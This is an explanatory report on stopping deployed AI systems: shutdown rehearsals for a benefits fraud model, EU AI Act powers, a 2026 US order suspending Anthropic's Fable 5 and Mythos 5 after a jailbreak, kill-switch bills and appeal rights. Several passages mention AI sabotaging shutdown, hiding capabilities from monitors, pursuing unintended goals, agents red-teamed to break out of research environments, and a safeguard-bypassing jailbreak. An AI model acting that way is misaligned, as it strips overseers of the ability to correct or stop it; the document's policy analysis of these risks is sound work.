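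Supervisors continue to find weaknesses in large firms' controls. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order worth $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked part of it, but $1.4 billion of shares sold across European exchanges before the trader cancelled the rest. UK regulators fined the firm £61.6 million in 2024. The Financial Conduct Authority found that Citigroup had no control that would have rejected the whole order, that the trader could dismiss a pop-up without reading all the warnings, and that internal alerts took too long to reach the right people.

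Trading is an easier case than public benefits in some respects. A trading firm can see its losses within seconds, while the benefits office may not learn for weeks that a hold was wrong. Exchanges also accept a standard message to cancel an order. But stopping the system doesn't end the harm in trading either, because a kill function cancels only orders that have not yet gone through. When Knight's software stopped, the firm still held billions of dollars' worth of unwanted positions and had to close them at a loss.

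### Stopping in a safe state

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them, with a stop button or something similar, and bring them to a "halt in a safe state". Those people must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

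The EU has postponed these duties along with other high-risk rules. When they apply, Article 14 will not set a maximum time for stopping a system or itself require a rehearsal. It also leaves developers and deployers to work out what a safe state is for each system, which is often the hardest part.

At the benefits office, the effect of shutting down the fraud model depends on what the payment software does with a claim that has no fraud score. If the software waits for a score, the shutdown freezes all 400 of the week's claims, which does far more damage than the 12 wrong holds the faulty update was adding. If it instead pays unscored claims on time and lists them for a later check, the office loses some money to fraud, but nobody misses their rent because of a late payment.

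So the model can fail closed while payments continue. OpenAI can tolerate refusing every request when Control Room breaks, because this mainly delays research. An office that copied the design without changing what happens downstream could cut off every claimant's income because of a fault in its own safety equipment.

Safe states differ between systems. A robot carrying a patient, for example, should put the patient down before it stops. Each system's safe state needs to be in writing before anyone has to shut the system down, along with the name of whoever checks that the system has reached it.

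### Who does the work while the system is off

A hospital can stop an AI system quickly if its staff are still doing the underlying work. The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from Epic Systems, a maker of medical records software, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020 the hospital switched the model off because COVID-19 had changed the mix of patients so much that the model was raising spurious alerts. The hospital's clinical AI committee made the decision, according to Finlayson and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021. The model only advised doctors and nurses, who were still examining every patient and could keep looking for sepsis without it.

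That fallback weakens if staff come to rely on the system. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four centres in Poland where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced AI and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. Still, a hospital can't assume that its doctors will perform as well after a shutdown as they did before it bought the system. Regular sessions without AI would keep them in practice and let the hospital measure how well they work without it.

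Capacity is easier to calculate. If checking a claim by hand takes nine minutes, the benefits office needs 60 hours of staff time a week to check its 400 claims. At $40 an hour, that costs $2,400, the shutdown cost used earlier. But the office also needs people who are available to do the work. If staff have only 45 hours a week, they will check 300 claims and the backlog will grow by 100 every week. After a month, the office will be a week behind, and managers may want the model back even if no one has repaired it.

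The office needs the fallback even if it never orders a shutdown, because its vendor's service may fail. On 11 December 2024, ChatGPT and OpenAI's API were down or degraded from 3:16 to 7:38 p.m. Pacific time, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage*. OpenAI identified the cause within minutes, but the fault had overwhelmed the software that manages its computer clusters, and recovery took hours. A company whose fallback was another product built on the same models would have lost both.

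### Systems with no single plug

Sceptics object that a modern AI system has no single plug to pull, because it may run on thousands of computers in several countries, controlled by different companies. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, raised a related worry in a September 2025 speech covered by TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*. He said that much safety work takes place in software and "assumes that you can pull the plug on the hardware". He wanted kill switches built into the hardware in case a model interfered with the software.

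Control Room partly solves this problem. However many computers a job uses, it needs permission to get output from a model, so its operator can stop it at that point. The benefits office could do something similar by sending all its AI traffic through one gateway. This works within a single organisation, provided that nobody sets up a second route, but it doesn't let anyone shut off a model for every organisation that uses it.

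The objection is much stronger for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Microsoft released one called WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and withdrew it about a day later because its team had missed a required safety test. By then people had downloaded it, and some put their copies back online. The developer of an open-weight model can remove its own download page, warn users and publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone stop using the old one.

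For a deployer, however, an open-weight model can be easier to shut down. If the benefits office runs its own copy on its own machines, it can stop it without a vendor's help. It can also keep last month's version for as long as it likes, since the vendor can't withdraw it without warning. But to shut the model down everywhere, someone has to persuade thousands of deployers to stop their copies. If a warning led 95 percent of 2,000 deployers to stop, 100 would still be running the model, not counting people who meant to misuse it. Developers therefore have to do more of their safety testing before they release the weights.

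### A timed stop

To test whether it can shut down the fraud model, the benefits office can stop the model and time each step. Trying this first on a faithful copy is safer, but copies often lack the real connections to payments and the vendor. After fixing the problems it finds, the office should also stop the live model during a quiet week.

1. Write down the safe state and a condition for abandoning the test, such as any real payment running a day late.
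2. Submit an invented claim that the model will wrongly hold, and start the clock when it does.
3. Let the usual monitors, duty manager and engineers respond without prompting, and record when the problem passes from one to the next. If nobody notices within a set time, record a failure of detection and have a welfare adviser phone it in.
4. After the engineers report that the model is off, keep submitting test claims and watching for new holds. The clock stops at the last action by the model or anything it set going.
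5. Run the fallback on the whole workload for at least a week.
6. Restart the model in stages, on the written order of the person who has that authority.
7. On the copy only, disconnect the stop control and check that the model halts.

The results might look like this.

| Event | Time | Minutes since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrongly holds the test claim | 9:00 | |
| A monitor raises an alert | 9:40 | 40 |
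| The duty manager opens it | 9:52 | 12 |
| The duty manager orders a shutdown | 10:37 | 45 |
| An engineer reports that the model is off | 10:41 | 4 |
| The last claim in the queue goes on hold | 10:56 | 15 |

The stop time is 116 minutes. The engineer would probably remember a four-minute shutdown, but execution took 19 minutes because the model had already scored a batch of claims and the payment software was still processing them. A faster switch could save only a few minutes. It would be better to reduce the duty manager's 45 minutes, probably by setting a written threshold for stopping.

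The test of the fallback needs to run for a full week because a staff shortage is hard to see on the first day. If 80 claims arrive each day and staff can check only 60, the backlog is 20 on Monday evening, which looks manageable, but it reaches 100 by Friday. The office should also have someone recheck a sample of the claims, since tired staff may keep up by checking less carefully.

Restarting a system also carries risks. In a write-up of one outage, OpenAI describes a protective circuit breaker that had paused some of the software assigning computers to models. Other software kept queuing changes based on increasingly outdated information. When the breaker was released, all the changes took effect at once and removed many model servers from service. The benefits office could cause a similar problem by feeding the fraud model a week's backlog all at once, using income figures that claimants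 have since corrected. It should refresh the data first and release the claims in small batches.

The office also has to check that the repair worked. If it restarts the model on a tenth of its claims, the model will process 40 in a week. The faulty version would wrongly flag about two of those and a healthy one about 0.8, so a week's results would reveal very little. Running the repaired model on 1,000 old claims with known outcomes is much more informative, because the faulty version would produce about 50 wrong flags and a healthy one about 20. The small live restart is still useful for checking the connections to other systems.

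OpenAI's restart in October followed a similar order. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of the research environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It resumed training without internet access, and it abandoned the model involved in the September incident instead of continuing to train it. A deployer can rarely start again with a new model, so it should keep the fallback staff on call for the first weeks after a restart in case the duty manager has to stop the system again.

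## Orders from regulators, courts and governments

The benefits office's timed stop depends on an order from its own duty manager. Other orders come from a regulator, a court or a minister, and the people who must carry them out had no say in the wording. They have to work out whether the order is genuine and whether their system can do what it requires.

### The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

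Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against being used for this. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else, and then spoke to the Treasury Secretary.

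The administration and Anthropic describe Friday differently. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an official who said the administration spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. The models were still running when that deadline passed at 2:30 p.m. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., about nine hours after the call and less than five hours after the order.

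The letter, from the Commerce Department, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included people living in the US who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, and some of Anthropic's own staff. The letter also warned of civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

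### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department acted under export control law by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions the letter cited. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second allows a licence requirement when an item might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. That provision does not easily explain why the order also covered a programmer in Canada.

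Lawyers also disagreed about whether someone who types a question into a model and reads the answer has received an export. Under the regulations, "releasing" controlled technology to a foreign national inside the US counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that ordinary use releases nothing, because the user never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

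Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the order more plausible. The regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. This theory supports a ban on dangerous answers better than a ban on all use. To justify the wider ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop dangerous answers.

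The two sides disagreed about that. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the single exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, but the letter contained no evidence to weigh against it.

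In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He said that other departments had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to.

### Who lost access and how it returned

Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working, so many customers could switch. But some may not have known where they were using Fable. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that business software could call the model indirectly, especially if it was set to adopt the latest version automatically.

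The UK AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), so an order meant to improve security interrupted an ally's safety testing. heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* reports that the network company Cisco and the security firm Dragos confirmed they could still use an older preview of Mythos, while other participants in the same programme, such as the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost access. The order named only the newer models, which probably explains why the preview stayed online.

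Legion LegalTech, a California legal software company with some Canadian developers working in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It asked the court to set the order aside, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential." Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The case therefore ended without settling whether Commerce had the power it used.

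Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that, in a separate dispute, a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk on 27 August, nearly six months after the Pentagon made it in early March. A suspension of less than three weeks can easily end before a court decides whether it was lawful.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a group of US companies and federal agencies, more than 100 in total according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June, Commerce ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer.

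Anthropic had also trained a new filter for the restored Fable. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but also stops more harmless coding requests. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. Some users complained of worse performance, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Customers who had tested their products with the original Fable needed to test them again.

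### When an order asks for a distinction the system can't make

If Anthropic had rushed out a nationality check that missed 1 percent of 10 million foreign users, about 100,000 people would still have had prohibited access, and each case could have been a violation. Cutting off US citizens by mistake broke no export rule, so Anthropic had good reason to switch the models off for everybody.

The exemption of 26 June was more practical because it covered named organisations and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic already approved organisations individually for Mythos, so it could restore their access without checking each user's nationality. Officials might have written a narrower order on 12 June if they had first asked how the company could distinguish between its users.

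Developers could publish in advance whether they can restrict access by account, organisation, country of connection, feature or model version, and how long each restriction takes. Collecting every user's nationality in case a government asks for it would be intrusive, and the next order might depend on a different attribute. But if a developer knows that it can isolate one group of customers in ten minutes, it can propose that during the first phone call.

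### Italy's block on ChatGPT and California's suspension of Cruise

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It cited a recent data leak, the lack of a legal basis for using personal data in training, and the absence of age checks. OpenAI then blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy. In April the Garante listed the changes it wanted, including clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data. OpenAI made enough of these changes for ChatGPT to return on 28 April, about four weeks after the block.

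OpenAI could confine that block to one country because a website can estimate a visitor's location from their internet address. The method is imperfect, since people can disguise their location, but users in other countries kept their service. OpenAI also knew from the published conditions what it had to do to get back online.

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars with immediate effect. The order still allowed Cruise to test cars with a safety driver.

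The department had clear authority because Cruise needed its permits to operate, but it still took 22 days to suspend them. The department said Cruise had not initially shown it footage of the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but in 2024 it admitted to filing a false report about the crash with federal regulators. A regulator that relies on the company for evidence can be slow to act even when it has strong powers. Cruise paused its driverless cars across the US two days after the suspension, and it had not regained its California driverless permits when General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

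### What the EU's AI Act allows

Four articles of the AI Act cover most of the steps between a developer's own decision and a public order. The EU's 2026 Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July, postponed two of them.

| Article | Who acts | What they must or may do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Developer of a high-risk system | Must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system it has reason to think breaks the Act | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as medical devices |
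| 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Must suspend use if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights | The same dates as Article 20 |
| 79 | National market surveillance authority | May investigate a risky system and order its correction, withdrawal or recall | Since 2 August 2026 |
| 93 | European Commission, through its AI Office | May require the developer of a general-purpose model to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Since 2 August 2026 |

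According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the December 2027 date covers stand-alone systems in areas such as access to essential services, so it would apply to the fraud model. Some systems already on the market by then will have a further grace period. Until the duties apply, a benefits office in the EU that keeps using a faulty model may break other laws, such as those on data protection or discrimination, but not Article 26. The Garante used data protection law against ChatGPT before the AI Act existed, and other authorities can still do the same.

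Under Article 79, the authority gives the company no more than 15 working days to fix or withdraw a system that breaks the rules. If the company does neither, the authority can provisionally ban or withdraw the system. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice. The procedure already applies, and national authorities can already enforce the bans on certain uses of AI, but they have fewer breaches to act on because the main high-risk duties have been postponed. The AI Office handles some cases itself, including those involving systems built by the same company as the underlying model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

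Article 93 is the closest European equivalent to the US order, though it works much more slowly. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says the AI Office may begin a structured dialogue with the developer before requiring anything. If the developer offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the European Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Otherwise it can require measures up to a recall, backed by fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission says it prefers to try informal compliance talks first.

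This gives a developer a fairer hearing than Anthropic got on 12 June. But Article 93 sets no deadline, and a recall can't retrieve copies of an open-weight model. None of the four articles gives claimants any power over the system, although Article 86 will give some of them a right to an explanation.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and other proposals

In the US, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026) would create a dedicated power to order a shutdown. The bill, H.R. 9917, would cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. It would not apply to the benefits office, and almost certainly not to the office's software company.

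These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider whether to require gentler measures too, including slowing a model, disabling one capability, or moving work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure.

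The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred outside structured testing:

- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system behaves in a way its developer or operator did not intend, and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage;
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
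- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The last category has no minimum level of harm. If a payment agent built on a covered model changed bank details when its operator wanted only an address update, a lawyer could argue that it was pursuing an unintended goal. The Secretary's order would have to be proportionate, which should rule out a national shutdown over one claimant's bank details, but companies would have to trust the Secretary's judgement. The June jailbreak probably wouldn't have qualified, because researchers had bypassed a safeguard but nobody had reported a model escaping control or causing large losses.

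A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or similar means. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. If the Secretary did not answer in that time, the request would count as refused. The order would stay in force throughout. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill would give a customer such as Legion no right to request reconsideration.

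A company that defies an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. For a company with the minimum annual revenue of $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day, the maximum fine would be roughly 15 times its daily revenue. For one with $50 billion, it would be about 15 percent of daily revenue. The largest developers might be able to afford several days of defiance, although the government could also ask a court to intervene. Other breaches of the bill could bring fines of up to $2 million a day.

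The bill does not require companies to rehearse a shutdown or finish one within a set time. After an order, they would have to carry out their duties "as soon as practicable", which leaves open whether five hours is soon enough.

Other efforts besides Lieu's include the proposed AI Emergency Button Act and an amendment with a similar aim, which the UK government rejected. California's governor issued an executive order in September 2026 on emergency shutoffs with independent verification.

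### The case for and against a government switch

The best argument for such powers is that a developer deciding whether to withdraw its own product has money and reputation at stake, while much of the possible harm falls on other people. New York's officials had a similar conflict of interest over their chatbot. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that governments should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks, provided third parties had assessed them and there were protections against political favouritism.

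Critics worry mainly about who would use the power and on what evidence. Sacks denied any connection between the June order and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). But the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the order, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with comparable hacking capabilities. A company could reasonably fear that officials would use a broad emergency power to punish it for refusing an unrelated request.

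Shutting down a model can also weaken defence against cyberattacks. Attackers may have other tools, while a hospital that relied on the withdrawn model can no longer use it to find flaws in its network. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders normally ask. But Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), said Anthropic had promoted its technology as dangerous and should not be surprised that a government believed it.

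*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes an independent agency with a wider choice of remedies. A narrow jailbreak might require only a repair and monitoring, while a more dangerous one could justify limiting access. In an acute emergency, the agency would have 72 hours to check the specific claim and could then issue a temporary order. It would have to publish written reasons within 30 days.

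If the agency missed a deadline, an order would lapse under Rasser's plan but stay in force under Lieu's bill. Rasser's rule is better for a company facing a mistaken order, but it could release a dangerous model because an understaffed agency was late. That is a real possibility, since the centre he would build on has about 30 staff. Rasser wants protected funding and argues that 72 hours is enough to check one claim against tests the agency has already done. A sensible compromise might be to let an order lapse only after a court or a second official has had a chance to extend it.

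### A mock order on a Friday night

The benefits office can rehearse all this with a regulator that agrees to take part. Suppose an email arrives at 9:40 p.m. on a Friday with an order that gives the office until midnight to stop the fraud model from holding payments to disabled claimants. The office's records do not reliably show who is disabled.

1. *Authenticate the order.* The on-call manager phones the regulator using a number from the office's own records, never one from the email. Until someone confirms the order, the manager takes only steps that are inexpensive and easy to reverse. Making the model's flags advisory costs about $15 for each working hour, on the earlier estimate of $600 a week, so there is little reason to wait. A full shutdown needs confirmation, or anyone who can forge a letterhead could switch off the office's systems.
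2. *Read its scope.* Staff write down which system, action and people the order covers and when it takes effect. They should notice that they can't pick out disabled claimants and that the order doesn't say whether existing holds must end. They ask the regulator about both.
3. *Comply.* The smallest action certain to satisfy the order is to stop the model from holding anyone's payment. The model can still advise caseworkers, so a total shutdown would be excessive. An engineer submits test claims to check that the restriction works, and saves the records.
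4. *Warn people who depend on the system.* Caseworkers need instructions before Monday morning, and the software company needs to know at once. If the mock order goes to the company instead, it must reach every customer and say what will stop working.
5. *Contest it if warranted.* The office's lawyer reads the order that night and decides whether to object, while staff continue to comply. If the office had only 48 hours to object, as companies would under Lieu's bill, its time would run out on Sunday evening.
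6. *Restore service lawfully.* On Monday, a caller says the matter is settled and the office can turn the holds back on. Staff should ask for this in writing, check which restrictions have ended, and get approval from whoever has authority to restart the model.

The controller should time each step and note who was waiting for whom. Some mock orders should be forgeries, perhaps with the right logo and a real official's name, to test whether the team obeys orders without verifying them. The authority table also needs a row for outside orders, naming who may accept one at night and who may decide to challenge it.

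Customers need their own test because they may get only an error message, not an order. A customer with a fallback ready can block one vendor's model at its gateway for an hour and see which tools fail. Greenberg Traurig advises customers to look for indirect connections and to record when access ended and which substitute they used. The tools that keep working need the closest check, since some may have switched to a model the customer hasn't tested.

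## What an appeal by an affected person requires

An order from a regulator or a duty manager can stop the fraud model from holding more payments, but it doesn't release the payment the model held last Tuesday or refund the late fee the claimant's landlord has since charged.

Correcting a system's wrong decisions can take years, even after the system is switched off. In 2015 Michigan stopped letting its unemployment software decide fraud cases without a person, after the software had wrongly accused tens of thousands of people. The state had already taken wages and tax refunds from some of them, and it agreed to a $20 million settlement with them in 2022.

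An appeal lets an affected person seek a correction without waiting for the organisation to find its own mistake. Appeals can also alert the organisation to a wider fault. If the benefits office had logged the reasons for successful appeals, a run of cases about irregular hours might have exposed the faulty update before the welfare adviser phoned.

### Notice, reasons and a way in

Claimants can't appeal a decision they don't know about, and a payment on hold looks much like a late one. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the state's rewritten AI law, requires two notices. A company must tell people before it uses a system to influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company must describe the system's role in plain language within 30 days. Even when a company follows both rules, a claimant may not learn about a hold until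 after their rent is due. The first notice can be a public posting with no information about their own payment, and the second can arrive as late as day 30.

The reasons must be specific enough to dispute. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber accused some drivers of fraud or of activities that might otherwise harm Uber, its users and others. A driver can deny such a vague accusation but can't disprove it. If the benefits office instead writes, "We held your payment because you reported 31 hours of work in the first week of October and your employer reported 12," the claimant can send a payslip. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on Colorado's rules by graduate student Kerry Thornhill, argues for reasons of this kind. People can't identify a wrong entry from a list of the categories of data a company used.

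The claimant also needs a channel they can use. A driver whose account the system has frozen can't appeal through the app or through a form that requires logging in. A phone line that closes at five is hard to reach for people with irregular hours, the group the faulty update harmed. Sometimes there is no channel at all. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) describes drivers who lost their work after Uber's systems detected supposed fraud, and who received no further explanation and no right to appeal.

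### A reviewer who can change the result

The Colorado General Assembly wrote an unusually precise definition of "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to approve, change or override the decision, and consider the available relevant primary evidence. They may not default to the system's output, and must have enough information to understand the system's purpose and limits, the kinds of data it used, and the main factors behind its output.

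The definition doesn't cover time. Suppose the fraud model holds 40 payments a week after the update, 20 of them wrongly, and 20 people appeal. If a proper review takes 45 minutes, the office needs 15 hours a week for reviews. A manager who sets aside five hours leaves 15 minutes for each case. That is probably too little time to read the payslips and phone an employer, so the easiest course is to leave the payment on hold.

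The definition also does not require the reviewer to be independent, so the caseworker who first accepted the flag could review the appeal. An office should give the case to someone else, for the same reason that it should not let a model's buyer investigate the model.

A reviewer's power to reverse a decision can also fail for technical reasons. For example, a reviewer might release a hold on a payment, only for the payment software to check the unchanged fraud score overnight and apply the hold again. The office can catch this by following a test appeal until the money reaches the bank and through the next payment date.

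The claimant may need the money before the review is over. An October draft of Colorado's rules would have required a company to pause the adverse outcome, where possible, while it corrected inaccurate data, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). The statute does not require this pause. The US Supreme Court went further for welfare payments in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), ruling that an agency must offer a hearing before it ends them. Lawyers could argue about whether a hold lasting weeks amounts to ending the payments.

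Pausing a hold during an appeal means paying some fraudulent claims. If each payment is $800 and the office later recovers half of what it wrongly pays, releasing a fraudulent claim costs $400. Leaving an honest claim on hold does about $500 of harm, on the earlier estimate. Releasing payments on appeal is therefore better when more than about 44 percent of the appealed holds are wrong (400 ÷ 900). Half of all holds are wrong after the update, compared with 29 percent (8 of 28) before it. The earlier rate would justify release only if honest claimants appealed more often than fraudsters, which they probably do, because an appeal brings closer scrutiny.

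A simpler arrangement is to release the payment if nobody has decided the appeal within five working days. The consequences of a slow review then fall on the office, which can speed up the process.

### Correcting the record and finding the others

If the office pays the claimant after a successful appeal but leaves the wrong hours on file, next month's claim will trigger the same hold. The reviewer has to correct the entry, have the model score the claim again and remove the fraud marker. Colorado's law gives people a way to correct inaccurate personal data, but it doesn't require a company to correct "opinions, predictions, scores". A company could therefore correct the hours and keep the score it had calculated from the wrong ones.

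Copies are harder to correct. The housing department may have received the fraud marker in a nightly transfer, and a debt collector may have received it in a spreadsheet. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires an organisation to tell each recipient about a correction unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. An office can't do this without a list of recipients, so it should start one before the first appeal arrives.

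The last step is to look for other people with the same problem. Suppose 100 claims were wrongly held during the five weeks the faulty update ran, 60 more than usual. If one in ten of these claimants appeals and wins, appeals correct ten decisions and leave 90 wrong. The quality team can extend its comparison of the two model versions to all five weeks of claims and list those that only the new version flags. This should find most of the extra 60. It won't find the other 40, because the old version makes those mistakes too, so the office still needs individual appeals.

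A team that handles appeals one at a time, with a target for closing cases, has little reason to investigate causes that several appeals share. The reviewer should have the power to open an investigation, and the office should set a threshold for starting one, such as three successful appeals with the same cause in a month.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

Many legal rights to human review apply only when a machine made the decision alone, so an organisation can avoid them by adding a person who approves whatever the software recommends. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered how much that person has to do when it ruled on three linked cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola on 4 April 2023.

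One case involved four drivers whom Uber had dismissed, three based in the UK and one in Portugal, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands*. Six UK drivers brought a second case against Uber to get their data, and three brought a similar case against Ola. WageIndicator reports that the Ola drivers wanted to know about their "fraud probability score" and "earning profile", and how the company allocated journeys.

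Uber argued that people had made the dismissal decisions. Its systems detected signs of fraud, but a specialist team investigated them and two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. A lower court accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court rejected it. According to Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers, the appeal court found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber's staff had made the decisions remotely, and the drivers had no chance to be heard in person. The court therefore treated the dismissals as solely automated.

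The court took the same view of several other decisions, including how the platforms assigned rides, calculated prices and rated drivers. It ordered Uber to explain how it used drivers' data and profiles to set pay and prices. It also refused to let the companies withhold relevant information as a trade secret, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

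The finding that the human review was symbolic rested on the evidence Uber produced, so another company with better evidence might win. Useful evidence would include records of what each reviewer read, whether the driver had replied, and how often reviewers disagreed with the software. Signatures from two reviewers prove very little if both saw only the same fraud score.

The drivers won, but it took years, and someone who has lost their income needs an answer in days. The first ruling in the dispute with Ola came in March 2021. The drivers' lawyer said he knew of no earlier case in which a court had found workers subject to automated decisions under the GDPR (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021). The appeal took two more years. In October 2023, a court found that Uber had still not fully complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

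### The rights that exist in December 2026

The table compares seven sets of rules. Some do not apply yet.

| Rule | Who it covers | What triggers it | Must a human review? | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 (EU, since 2018) | People whose personal data an organisation uses to decide about them | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Yes, on request, if the decision rests on a contract or consent | Where a law authorises the decision, that law sets the safeguards |
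| AI Act Article 86 (EU, start date unclear) | People affected by a deployer's use of a listed high-risk system | A decision based on its output that significantly affects them, and that they think harms their health, safety or rights | No, only an explanation | Critical infrastructure; restrictions in other laws; cases where EU law already gives the right |
| UK GDPR Articles 22A to 22D (since 5 February 2026) | People whose personal data an organisation uses to decide about them | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Yes, on request | Decisions made before that date |
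| Platform Work Directive (EU, national laws due by 2 December 2026) | People who work through digital platforms, whether or not they are employees | A decision that an automated system takes or supports | Yes, and a person must decide to suspend or close an account | Some workers who count as business users under another EU law |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (decisions from 1 January 2027) | Consumers, employees and job applicants | An adverse outcome that a system materially influenced | Yes, if commercially reasonable | Many health and insurance decisions; fraud prevention; state and local government |
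| California privacy rules (from 1 January 2027) | Californians dealing with larger businesses | A system that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in a significant decision | Only if the business offers an appeal in place of an opt-out | Some hiring and work allocation; government bodies |
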